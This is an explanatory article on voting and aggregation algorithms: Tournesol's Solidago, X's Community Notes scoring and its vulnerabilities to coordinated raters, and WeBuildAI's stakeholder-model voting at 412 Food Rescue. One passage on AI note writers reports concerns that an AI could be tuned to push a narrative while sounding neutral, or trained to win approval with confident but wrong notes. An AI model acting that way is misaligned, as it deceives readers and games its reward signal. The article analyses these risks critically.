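A second set of tests looked at users who mainly compare videos they already like. This reduced accuracy, especially when the alignment step had a small L and could barely adjust anyone's scale. The smallest L in these tests was 1, but Tournesol's documentation now gives 0.1 as the default for that step, so its scales may be harder to correct than any in the simulation. Tournesol can have 100 calibration users, compared with 30 users in total in the simulation, which makes up for some of the difference but probably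 not all of it.

These tests used the regularised median, according to their configuration files, so they provide little evidence about the 20% quantile that Tournesol relies on to favour consensus. The attackers in the tests also didn't adapt to the rules or concentrate on a few obscure videos, where Solidago is weakest. The developers acknowledge that the pipeline as a whole has no proof of security, although several of its steps have their own guarantees.

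Other researchers could fill some of these gaps without Tournesol's help. Its public code package, *Algorithms for Secure Algorithmic Governance*, includes the simulated experiments, and researchers shouldn't need access to the platform to change the aggregation rule or the attackers' behaviour.

Tournesol has used Solidago since September 2023. By 2024 the software was handling over 190,000 comparisons, so it can support a real platform. But a full update took 40 minutes on a small server, so contributors couldn't immediately see the effect of a comparison. More recent figures are scarce. Tournesol's browser extension had about 3,000 users in June 2026, according to a third-party tracker, but people can also contribute through the website, so we can't infer from this whether the platform has grown or shrunk.

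Tournesol's successful operation doesn't show that its scores are good, because there is no answer key for which videos deserve a wider audience. The developers didn't survey users systematically, though several active contributors told them that the new algorithm interpreted their comparisons better. They also haven't measured whether Tournesol changes what people watch.

They also suspect that its contributors are far from representative of the public, a problem that neither trust scores nor robust averaging can fix. Giving more voting rights to contributors from under-represented groups could help, but it would also give attackers a reason to pretend to belong to those groups.

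## Publishing only what opposed groups both find helpful

Tournesol's 20% quantile lowers the score of a video that a fifth of its raters dislike, whoever those raters are. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, estimates which raters usually disagree with one another, and X publishes a note only if raters on both sides find it helpful. This approach is called bridging, and Community Notes is its best-known example. Meta has adopted the algorithm, and TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems.

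A note is usually a sentence or two on why a post may be misleading, with links to sources. Contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A new note starts with the status "needs more ratings" and can become "not helpful" or "helpful". If it becomes "helpful", everyone sees it under the post. The status can change until the note is two weeks old, when X locks it.

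### From ratings to a helpfulness score

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core of the algorithm. It is a form of matrix factorisation, a technique that recommender systems use to predict which films someone will like. It models every rating as a sum:

predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

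The first term is the same for everybody. Leniency is high for raters who call most notes helpful and low for those who call few helpful. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, mostly between −1 and 1. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints is positive when their signs match, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they differ, which lowers it. The note's helpfulness is the approval that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain.

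The algorithm estimates all the terms together from the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, so people who have rated the same notes alike get similar viewpoints. On X, the resulting axis usually matches political orientation. X repeats the calculation every hour, estimating about nine million numbers each time, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

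Once the raters' leniency and viewpoints are known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. Each point on the graph is a rating minus the global average and the rater's leniency, plotted against the rater's viewpoint. Selvam and colleagues use 0.17 for both the global average and a typical rater's leniency, so "helpful" from a typical rater becomes 0.66 and "not helpful" becomes −0.34. (The global average is far below the real average rating of about 0.6 because the fit spreads that average over several terms.) The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint 0, midway between the camps, is the note's helpfulness.

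Here are two invented notes, each with 100 typical raters. The last two rows include X's penalties.

| | Partisan note | Broadly accepted note |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with viewpoint −0.5 | 10, all "not helpful" | 50, of whom 40 say "helpful" |
| Raters with viewpoint 0.5 | 90, all "helpful" | 50, of whom 40 say "helpful" |
| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (slope) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness (height at 0) | 0.19 | 0.42 |

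The core algorithm requires a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, so only the second note qualifies. More supporters from the same camp would hardly help the first note, because its line has to rise from about −0.34 on one side to about 0.66 on the other and is still low in the middle.

Suppose instead that only the camp at 0.5 rates a note and everyone in it approves. All the points then lie in one place, so a line through them could have any slope, and the penalties determine which line is chosen. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the fit attributes most of the approval to shared viewpoint. Twenty such ratings give a score of 0.24, and more of them cannot raise it above 0.29.

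### Why so many notes wait for ratings

The penalty on helpfulness also pulls every score towards zero, most strongly when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte works out that it has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that show no helpfulness at all:

score = average residual × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of real ratings, and a residual is what remains of a rating after subtracting the global average, the rater's leniency and the shared viewpoint. A note whose residuals average 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. The table assumes typical raters, a note with no slant and no "somewhat helpful" ratings.

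| Average residual | Raters who say "helpful" | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 100% | 14 |
| 0.60 | 94% | 18 |
| 0.50 | 84% | 36 |
| 0.45 | 79% | 72 |
| 0.40 | 74% | never enough |

This *shrinkage* stops X from publishing a note just because its first five raters happened to like it, and it makes low-effort coordinated support less effective. It also leaves many notes waiting for more ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that failed only the 0.40 requirement in a reconstruction of the core model. About a third already had a high enough average residual but too few ratings. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

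Shrinkage also breaks the monotonicity rule that a judgement in an item's favour should never lower its score. Suppose a note has 18 ratings with an average residual of 0.6, which puts it just over the publication threshold. A very lenient rater (leniency 0.5) then rates it helpful. That rating's residual is only 0.33, so the note's score falls from 0.400 to 0.398. X has a small buffer for this situation, so a published note may have to fall below 0.39 before it disappears.

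### What the notes achieve on X

By January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes and submitted 127 million ratings. Selvam and colleagues count 7.9% of the notes as helpful, 4.0% as not helpful and 88.1% as still needing ratings. The helpful share peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% in May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Of the 857,256 notes in Laprevotte's data, written between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or about one in nine.

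Some notes are bad and several may compete for the same post, so a low share isn't a failure in itself. A study that Truong and colleagues cite is more worrying, because it found that 74% of the misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it. Writers also seem to get discouraged. The proportion still active six months after their first note dropped from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, and people whose notes never appear are less likely to continue.

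The notes that do appear come late, after an average delay of 26 hours according to Truong and colleagues. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an advisory opinion from March 2026, quotes an analysis that put the average at 65.7 hours after the original post.

Lateness matters because a note can only affect people who haven't yet shared the post. Laprevotte cites studies in which notes cut resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%, and others in which notes historically arrived after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate that a typical note prevents about a tenth of total resharing. The figures come from separate studies, but the estimate fits research on the gradual roll-out of Community Notes, which found only a limited reduction in overall engagement with misinformation.

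Fast-moving events are the hardest case. During the riots that followed a 2024 stabbing in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note, according to research that the Oversight Board cites.

The evidence on accuracy is better, though narrow. Laprevotte reports that medical professionals judged 98% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. A careful volunteer can find good sources on vaccines, so the figure may not hold for disputed claims about a war or an election.

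### AI note writers

Since July 2025, X has let outside users run AI systems that write and submit notes. Human contributors rate these notes like any others, so they also need approval from both sides.

This does nothing about the shortage of ratings and may well make it worse. The notes in Laprevotte's data came in at nearly 90,000 a month, more than twice the average for the programme's first four years. The programme was growing anyway, so AI doesn't account for all of the increase, but each extra note needs ratings from the same people. *Supernotes*, a 2024 project that Laprevotte describes, uses AI in a way that puts less strain on raters. It merges the notes already proposed for a post into one and uses a second model to predict which version raters would find helpful.

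The Oversight Board warns that someone could tune an AI writer to favour one narrative while sounding neutral, and that models trained on similar data could make notes more uniform and crowd out minority views. Training an AI writer on past ratings also creates a problem familiar from reward models, because it teaches the writer to win approval, and raters can approve of a confident, well-phrased note that is wrong. Meta told the Board that it doesn't plan to accept notes from AI writers, although people may use AI to help draft notes they submit themselves.

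### Meta's version

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It built the system from X's open-source code but has published neither its own version nor the underlying ratings, so outsiders have to rely on the company's figures.

In September 2025, Meta said it published about 6% of notes. A year later it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July 2026. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) treats the 50,000 as published notes, which is one for every 28 contributors. X published almost twice that many notes in ten months.

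The number of notes is also a poor guide to which posts get them. The news site Indicator checked posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. On Instagram 3.0% of them carried a corrective note, compared with 20.5% on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as under the fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's. Both accounts can be true, since contributors may be annotating many posts that professional fact-checkers would not have chosen to check.

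Meta could show a post less often after a fact-checker rated it false, but a note does not affect a post's distribution.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, advised Meta on where to introduce the notes outside the United States. It recommended leaving out countries in conflict and, at least at first, those with repressive governments or a history of large disinformation networks. It did not assess how well the notes work in the United States. Meta told the Board that it had detected no attempts to game the system, which is mildly reassuring at best because a successful attempt would have gone undetected.

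Meta's reply, *Community Notes PAO* (last updated in June 2026), accepts the Board's main recommendation in part. Three months later, Meta began tests in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. According to *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026), the public can't see the notes during the tests, and professional fact-checking continues in those countries for now.

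### One axis for every disagreement

The algorithm gives each rater a single viewpoint number, so it can represent only one division among raters, whichever best explains their ratings. This limitation causes more trouble as the system expands beyond the United States. An expert consulted by the Oversight Board pointed out that in a country with a clear left-right divide, contributors might still split mainly over whether a post contains memes or supports a certain football star. The algorithm would then reward agreement between people who like memes and people who don't.

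The outcome could be worse where two large groups oppose each other but share a prejudice against a third. Both could rate a false note about the third group as helpful, and the note would then look like a good example of bridging. South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence of this pattern in notes about India, where religion, caste, language and party overlap. The Board considered the evidence limited but the risk plausible.

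The obvious fix is to give each rater several viewpoint numbers, which experts told the Board is technically possible. Selvam and colleagues are wary, because extra dimensions might capture writing style or humour, and the algorithm would then require agreement across divisions that don't matter. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add that a typical rater has rated fewer than 1% of notes, which is very little data for estimating more numbers per person. They also note that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, which is good support for using a single axis in America but weak support for using one in India.

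### How often the algorithm gets it wrong

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, so Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known properties. They generated 1.84 million ratings in a pattern that matched X's data and ran X's algorithm on them. They then calculated four error rates by comparing the algorithm's decisions with the notes' true helpfulness. In a separate hypothetical example, 300 of 1,000 notes are truly helpful, and the algorithm publishes 240 notes, 180 of them helpful.

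| Error rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay unpublished | 120 of 300, or 40% |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 60 of 240, or 25% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 60 of 700, or 9% |
| Waste | Share of unpublished notes that are helpful | 120 of 760, or 16% |

The same decisions score fairly well on the last two measures and poorly on the first two, as the simulations roughly showed. Infiltration and waste rarely exceeded 20%. Suppression was around 40% even under favourable conditions with only honest raters, and exceeded 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. Pollution approached 80% when the notes were highly polarised.

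Sparse ratings seem to cause much of this. In a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, suppression was 1.3% and pollution 7%. Some of the suppression is also deliberate, because the algorithm holds a note back until enough people have rated it. Truong and colleagues count a note as helpful if its true score is at least 0.40 and it isn't too slanted, even if it has few ratings. Many of the errors were also near misses. In the baseline simulation, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication.

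### When some raters are dishonest

Truong and colleagues then added raters who score unhelpful notes normally but mark down helpful ones. When about 12% of all raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

The collapse is sudden because of a filter that normally protects the system. The filter drops raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the notes' final statuses. It catches most dishonest raters when there are few of them. Once they make up around 12% of raters, they start to change the final statuses, so their ratings match and the filter keeps them.

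In another version, the dishonest raters marked down only helpful notes with a particular slant. Suppressing all of those notes took about 20% of raters, and the algorithm still treated other notes normally. If honest raters are polarised or mostly rate notes from their own side, dishonest raters can suppress 90% of the targeted notes while making up as little as 5% of all raters.

These percentages are shares of all raters. X's data contained 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 12% would be nearly 140,000 accounts. Although phone numbers can be cheap, X also requires a verified one for each account. Disabling the entire system therefore looks difficult.

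Suppressing particular notes takes far fewer accounts. In Laprevotte's simulation of the core model, a single hostile rating from an established account removed 24% of the published notes it targeted, and five such ratings removed 66%. Five accounts trying to get waiting notes published succeeded with only 4% of them. The difference makes sense because published notes tend to score only just above the threshold for publication, with a median of 0.416 in Laprevotte's reconstruction.

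Neither simulation includes all of X's safeguards. Selvam and colleagues describe *correlated rater detection*, which looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and can discard their ratings. It should help against a coordinated group, though less against the uncoordinated raters in the 12% scenario. The buffer for published notes also helps a little. But several of X's other safeguards can only prevent publication, so they don't help a good note that hostile raters have pushed below the threshold.

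### Agreement that only looks broad

Bridging is meant to be hard to fake, because a thousand supporters from one camp can't substitute for a few from the other. Selvam and colleagues examined the weak point in this reasoning, which is that the algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint only from their past ratings. A group can therefore give the accounts it controls rating histories that place them on opposite sides. When those accounts all support the same note, the line through their ratings is high in the middle and nearly flat, and the core model can't distinguish this from real agreement.

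The researchers calculated how many extra ratings would lift real notes less than two weeks old over the 0.40 threshold. Fewer than ten would have been enough for up to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median of 0.24, if the accounts adding them could have any viewpoint found among real raters. With the narrower range of viewpoints that the researchers' simulated accounts achieved, the figure was 7.0%. Fewer than ten ratings would have lifted at most 1% of the lowest-scoring quarter of notes, and none of those that scored low enough for X to label them "not helpful".

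Their analysis also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose twenty typical raters, all with viewpoint −0.5, call a note helpful. With X's penalties, the line slopes down from left to right and the note scores 0.24. Then someone with viewpoint −1 calls it "not helpful". This pulls down the far left end of the line, which flattens it and raises its height at 0, the note's score, to 0.28. If the same person had said "helpful", the score would have risen only to 0.25.

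If the twenty had approved because the note flattered their viewpoint, a person further out in the same direction should have liked it even more. That person's disapproval is evidence that shared viewpoint wasn't the reason, so the model attributes more of the approval to the note itself. The inference is defensible, but it is a perverse way to count votes, and Selvam and colleagues call the effect arguably undesirable. The effect occurs only when existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is more extreme.

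X's other rules would stop the note in this example. A published note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the axis, and it has none from the right. The same rule gives little protection against faked breadth, since accounts placed on both sides satisfy it automatically. Other safeguards fit that threat better:

- Correlated rater detection has more to work with each time the same accounts support another note.
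- X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that depends on them must collect more ratings.
- Raters can tick reasons such as missing or unreliable sources. Enough of these complaints raise the bar from 0.40 to 0.50.
- Publication brings a note to the attention of many more contributors, whose honest ratings can remove it again.

The 10.7% figure excludes all of these, so it describes only the core model and overstates how exposed X's full system is. But Selvam and colleagues used a simple step-by-step search, and a better one might show that fewer ratings are enough. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, so they have an interest in its reputation. They also had the means to fix the problem, and did so before publishing.

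### Asking a random sample

Because contributors can normally choose which notes to rate, X now also asks a random sample of contributors to rate notes and calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't publish the note.

A group can send all its accounts to the same note, but it can't choose which of them X will ask. If X asked one contributor in a hundred at random, the group would need about a thousand accounts to get ten into the sample. Honest contributors can still rate whatever they like, so the check doesn't slow down ordinary rating.

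The check's reliability depends on sampled ratings, though, and these are scarce. In one group of 11,498 notes that X hadn't published, Laprevotte found that only 635 had the three sampled ratings needed for even a crude grade. X may collect more for notes that are close to publication. The check can block a note with artificial support, but it can't rescue a good note that a hostile group has kept from being published.

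### Giving careful raters more influence

Goyal and colleagues would change how the core model treats raters. At present, once it has allowed for leniency and viewpoint, everyone's rating has equal influence on the note's score. They multiply the note's helpfulness by a new number for each rater, called *quality sensitivity*:

predicted rating = global average + leniency + (quality sensitivity × helpfulness) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

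The number starts at 1. It rises if a rater's judgements, after the same allowances, closely follow the scores that notes eventually get, and falls towards 0 if they don't. Someone who rates at random or along party lines therefore loses influence.

This resembles the Dawid-Skene method of estimating reliability from agreement, but it does not give raters more weight for being predictable. A rater who always supports their own side is very predictable, so weighting raters by predictability would give the most extreme partisans the most weight. Goyal and colleagues found this when they tried a standard weighting of that kind, while their own measure had almost no relationship with how extreme a rater was.

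The test used 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Quality sensitivity was fairly stable for active people. Estimates from two random halves of each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 among those with 20 to 50. The adjustments are modest. The median rater keeps a normal weight, and the bottom 1% drop to less than half the normal weight.

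The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach a given accuracy, which could shorten the queue. But Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy against each model's own later estimates, and a model's estimates can stabilise quickly at wrong values. They acknowledge this and add a simulation with known answers, in which the average squared error fell from 0.194 to 0.143 with 30% bad raters.

They also simulated groups of real raters marking down good notes from the other side. The targeted notes moved 8–39% less than under the current model in squared distance, or about 4–22% less in ordinary distance. So a group with a good record can still do plenty of harm, and the new number gives people a reason to build such a record before attacking. Raters whose opinions don't fit the single axis may also lose influence, because the model can't distinguish ratings based on an unusual principle from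 noise.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte keeps the existing estimates of raters' leniency and viewpoints but replaces the rule for when to publish. X would publish a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for each of at least five earlier notes when X published them. The comparison uses four measures for each side of the viewpoint axis: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. The new note has to match or beat each of those earlier notes on all eight measures, so strong support on the left can't make up for weak support on the right.

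The note must also have a minimum amount of support, and it must still qualify after one hypothetical rating of maximum opposition is added. No note that X has rejected may match or exceed its evidence on all eight measures. Because the rule adds up support without shrinking it, an extra favourable rating can never count against a note.

Laprevotte replayed the 857,256 recent notes under this rule. The rule would have published 105,019 of them, compared with X's 91,670. These included three quarters of the notes X published and 35,945 that X had left out. For notes that both published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, which won't make much difference to a post that peaks on its first afternoon. The mean gain was 9.3 hours, because X takes very long to publish some notes.

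The randomly sampled ratings, an independent check on quality, were 86% favourable for the added notes, about the same as for notes that only X published, and 92% for notes that both published. However, about a third of the additions published before the two-week lock were premature, as they no longer qualified when the lock took effect. Rechecking notes until the lock would leave 22,351 additions, with 91% favourable ratings.

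The proposal also changes which attacks are easy. The table shows the share of targeted notes that established accounts could flip in simulations where X uses the precedent rule alongside its core model. Under the stricter version, a note must still qualify when one of its supporting ratings is removed.

| Attack | Core model alone | With precedent rule | With stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
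| One account suppresses a published note | 24% | 6% | 8% |
| Five accounts suppress a published note | 66% | 53% | 56% |
| Five accounts get a waiting note published | 4% | 18% | 12% |
| Ten accounts get a waiting note published | 18% | 48% | 44% |

A note now has two ways to qualify, which makes notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a missing correction does more damage than a false one. X's sampled-rater check targets artificial support, so it might offset some of the extra risk, but the simulation doesn't include it. The stricter version also loses much of the benefit, with 19,927 additions and a median lead of about ten minutes.

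Since late 2025, X has itself tried to shorten the queue by using a second model, the Gaussian scorer, to publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has first scored them. Laprevotte compared the precedent rule with a reconstruction of this scorer, loosened until it added about as many notes as the rule did. Sampled raters preferred the notes that only the loosened scorer added by two percentage points, so X might get a similar improvement by adjusting a threshold it already has.

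## Letting models of stakeholders vote: the WeBuildAI framework

Under WeBuildAI, computer models of stakeholders' priorities rank the possible recipients of each donation handled by 412 Food Rescue, a food-delivery nonprofit in Pittsburgh. The nonprofit can't poll its donors and volunteers about every delivery, because one dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. X, by contrast, can't publish a note until enough people have rated it.

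Lee and colleagues developed the system over a year with 412 Food Rescue, which wanted to reduce its dispatchers' workload and spread donations more evenly. Dispatchers tended to pick recipients that were convenient or that they remembered from recent deliveries, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Simply keeping trips short would have favoured wealthier areas, where many of the donors are.

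### Building a model of each person

The researchers first chose which factors the models could use, taking those that stakeholders had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. Three describe the neighbourhood a recipient serves: its poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food. The others are travel time, the number of clients, the weeks since the last donation, the number of donations in the past three months, and whether the donated food is a common type. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have led participants to guess the clients' race, age or gender.

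The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. In the first session, each answered 40–50 randomly generated comparisons, choosing which of two recipients should get a donation. The researchers then fitted a linear Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers, with one weight for each factor.

The model assumes that a participant perceives each recipient's score with a random error drawn from a bell curve. With the usual scaling, this gives

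P(A preferred to B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose someone's weights are 3 for the poverty rate, −2 for travel time and 0 for everything else. Recipient A is 30 minutes away in an area with 40% poverty, and recipient B is 6 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty. The software rescales each factor to run from 0 to 1, which for these two factors means dividing by 60. A scores 3 × 40/60 − 2 × 30/60, or 1.0, and B scores 0.3. The gap of 0.7 means a 76% chance that this person chooses A.

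A linear model can't represent every opinion. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, but with a single weight for size, the score can only rise or fall steadily as size increases. The researchers tried adding squared terms, which captured this pattern but made the predictions slightly less accurate overall, probably because there was too little data to estimate the extra weights.

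In the second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand. They assigned points to the factors, tried the rule on a few comparisons and adjusted it. This led some of them to revise their views. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, decided that size shouldn't matter. After this session, 13 participants answered another 50–100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

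Fifteen people stayed for the third session and chose between their two models. The researchers presented the models as graphs labelled X and Y, without revealing which was which. They also showed how well each model predicted the person's answers to 50 new comparisons, and went through the cases where a model was wrong or the two models disagreed. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their handwritten rule.

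Among the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of the new answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%. The comparison somewhat favours the learned models, because many participants had retrained their model after writing their rule. Lee and colleagues also don't report how often people gave the same answer to a repeated question, so some errors may be due to inconsistent answers rather than bad models.

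A person's learned model and handwritten rule sometimes reflected different priorities. Comparisons made one staff member think about daily operations, so her learned model emphasised travel time, while her handwritten rule favoured poorer areas. She chose the learned model, which she found more practical. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his handwritten rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. Predictive accuracy therefore can't determine which model represents a person better.

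### The Borda vote

For each donation, every model ranks all the available recipients, and the Borda rule converts the rankings into points. If there are m recipients, a model's first choice gets m − 1 points, its second choice m − 2, and its last choice 0. The recipient with the most points comes first.

All but one participant thought a person's influence should depend on their role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors put themselves last or joint last, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. The software divides each group's votes equally among its members. Out of 100 votes, each staff member therefore has about 15, each recipient organisation 3, each volunteer just over 3 and each donor just under 2.

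In this invented example, a donation has three possible recipients. Near is close to the donor but serves a wealthier area, Far serves the poorest area, and Middle lies between them in both respects. To keep the arithmetic short, everyone in a group ranks the recipients the same way.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for Near | Points for Middle | Points for Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Near, Middle, Far | 92 | 46 | 0 |
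| Recipients | 24 | Far, Middle, Near | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Middle, Far, Near | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors | 11 | Middle, Near, Far | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 103 | 130 | 67 |

Middle wins with 130 points out of a possible 200, although only 30 votes put it first. Near would have won if only first choices counted.

The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients as recommendations, each with its Borda score, its average rank in each stakeholder group and the factors on which it stands out, and then makes the decision. Almost all the participants wanted a human to keep this role. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know that a certain recipient loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

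### Replaying past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 donations that 412 Food Rescue had handled between March and August 2018. For each one, the software chose among recipients that accepted that type of food and were open long enough to receive it. The researchers compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Models' vote |
|---|---|---|
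| Gini index (0 = everyone gets the same, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations that went to the bottom half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have been more equal still, with a Gini index of 32, so the lower inequality isn't impressive by itself. The vote also sent more food to poorer areas and shortened the typical trip, which is more impressive because these two aims were supposed to conflict. Dispatchers who relied on memory were probably overlooking recipients that were both closer and needier, while the software considers every eligible recipient each time.

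It is less clear that stakeholder participation caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't test a formula written by the staff alone, which might have done about as well. The replay also couldn't show whether the chosen recipients would have accepted the food or a volunteer would have signed up to deliver it. Lee and colleagues had built the tool into 412 Food Rescue's existing software, but when they published in 2019, they were still planning a trial on live donations.

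### What participants thought of it

Participants generally considered the process fair. All of them said that 412 Food Rescue's openness to different groups had improved their opinion of the algorithm or the organisation, and eight became more sympathetic to the organisation, in some cases because they had found the decisions hard themselves. Staff learned from the models that many volunteers gave need as much weight as short trips, which staff had assumed mattered most to volunteers. Staff also discovered that some of them had been favouring medium-sized recipients while others favoured large ones.

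For one volunteer in her twenties, seeing the other models had the opposite effect. The staff's average model gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. She concluded that the organisation held different principles from hers, and she trusted it less. She still thought the algorithm was fair, but she worried that other participants might not have put as much effort into their models. Her reaction is reasonable, since publishing people's models can reveal a disagreement that a vaguer mission statement would hide.

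These opinions come from a small group of people who had answered an email from 412 Food Rescue. All but one of them were white, and the researchers who collected their opinions had also built the system with them. The people who eat the donated food took no part, because they usually don't know which service delivered it and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff of food pantries and shelters spoke for them instead.

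### Why the Borda rule tolerates errors in the models

A learned model will rank some recipients differently from the person it represents. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for voting rules that would usually give the same result despite these errors. They proved that the Borda rule is robust to them, but that a large family of majority-based rules is not. Whenever the majority's preferences between every pair of recipients form a consistent ranking, these rules must adopt it.

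For example, suppose 101 models rank ten recipients. 51 models put X immediately above Y, and the other 50 put Y first and X last. A majority ranks X above Y, but only by one vote. Under the Borda rule, Y finishes 399 points ahead of X, because it gains 9 points on X in each of the 50 rankings and loses only 1 point in each of the other 51.

Prediction errors are most likely when a person considers two recipients almost equally good. If one of the 51 models puts X and Y in the wrong order, the majority switches to Y. Under the Borda rule, the same error changes a lead from 399 points to 401. Borda scores add up many small differences in position, so random errors tend to cancel out.

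This doesn't make the Borda result fairer, because someone who believes in majority rule would say that X should have won. The protection also depends on errors being random. If many people favour medium-sized recipients and none of their linear models can represent that preference, the models all err in the same direction and voting doesn't cancel the errors out.

Unequal weights reduce the protection further. When the staff's three models have almost half the votes, the other models are less able to cancel out their errors. If all the models' errors were independent and equally large, the weighted vote of 23 models would cancel them about as well as a vote of 12 models with equal weights.

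### Self-driving cars and kidney exchanges

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whom it should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18 million of these answers from 1.3 million people. They fitted a linear model to each person's answers, then averaged everyone's weights into a single model. Averaging is necessary because a car about to crash doesn't have time to run 1.3 million models.

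They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once there is a single averaged model. That model treats a whole society's preferences as random variation around one set of scores. The option with the highest score wins, or ties for first, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option do worse because someone ranked it higher.

In a test on 3,000 dilemmas, the averaged model chose the same option as a Borda vote of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. This supports the averaging step but doesn't show that the individual models were right. Each visitor answered about 14 comparisons, while each model had 23 weights, so very different sets of weights could fit the same person's answers equally well. In a simulation with 20 weights, even 30 comparisons per person led to the correct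 winner only 75% of the time. That simulation had just 20 voters, and with a million, many more of the random errors should cancel. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) avoids relying on inaccurate individual models by treating each country as a voter.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues studied a decision that real algorithms already make. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are medically incompatible with them. Sometimes several sets of swaps would allow the same maximum number of transplants, and the algorithm has to choose one.

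The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients should count, and used the three most common kinds of answer: age, health-related behaviour and general health. A second group of 289 people then compared eight patient profiles, such as a 30-year-old who rarely drank and a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission. Each person judged all 28 pairs. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's pooled answers gave the most popular profile a score of 1 and the least popular 0.003.

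The adapted algorithm still maximises the number of transplants and uses these scores only to break ties. In simulations of five years of matching, the standard and adapted versions each matched about 62% of patients. But under the adapted version, patients with the most popular profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the least popular one. Almost all of this effect occurred among pairs that are hard to match because of their blood types, such as those with a type O patient.

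Noothigattu and colleagues object that such scores don't measure how much a transplant is worth. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable. The objection is correct but seems to matter little here, because when Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with numbers between 0.993 and 1 that kept the same ranking, the algorithm matched nearly the same kinds of patients.

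| | Food rescue | Moral Machine | Kidney exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23 stakeholders | 1.3 million website visitors | 289 paid online workers |
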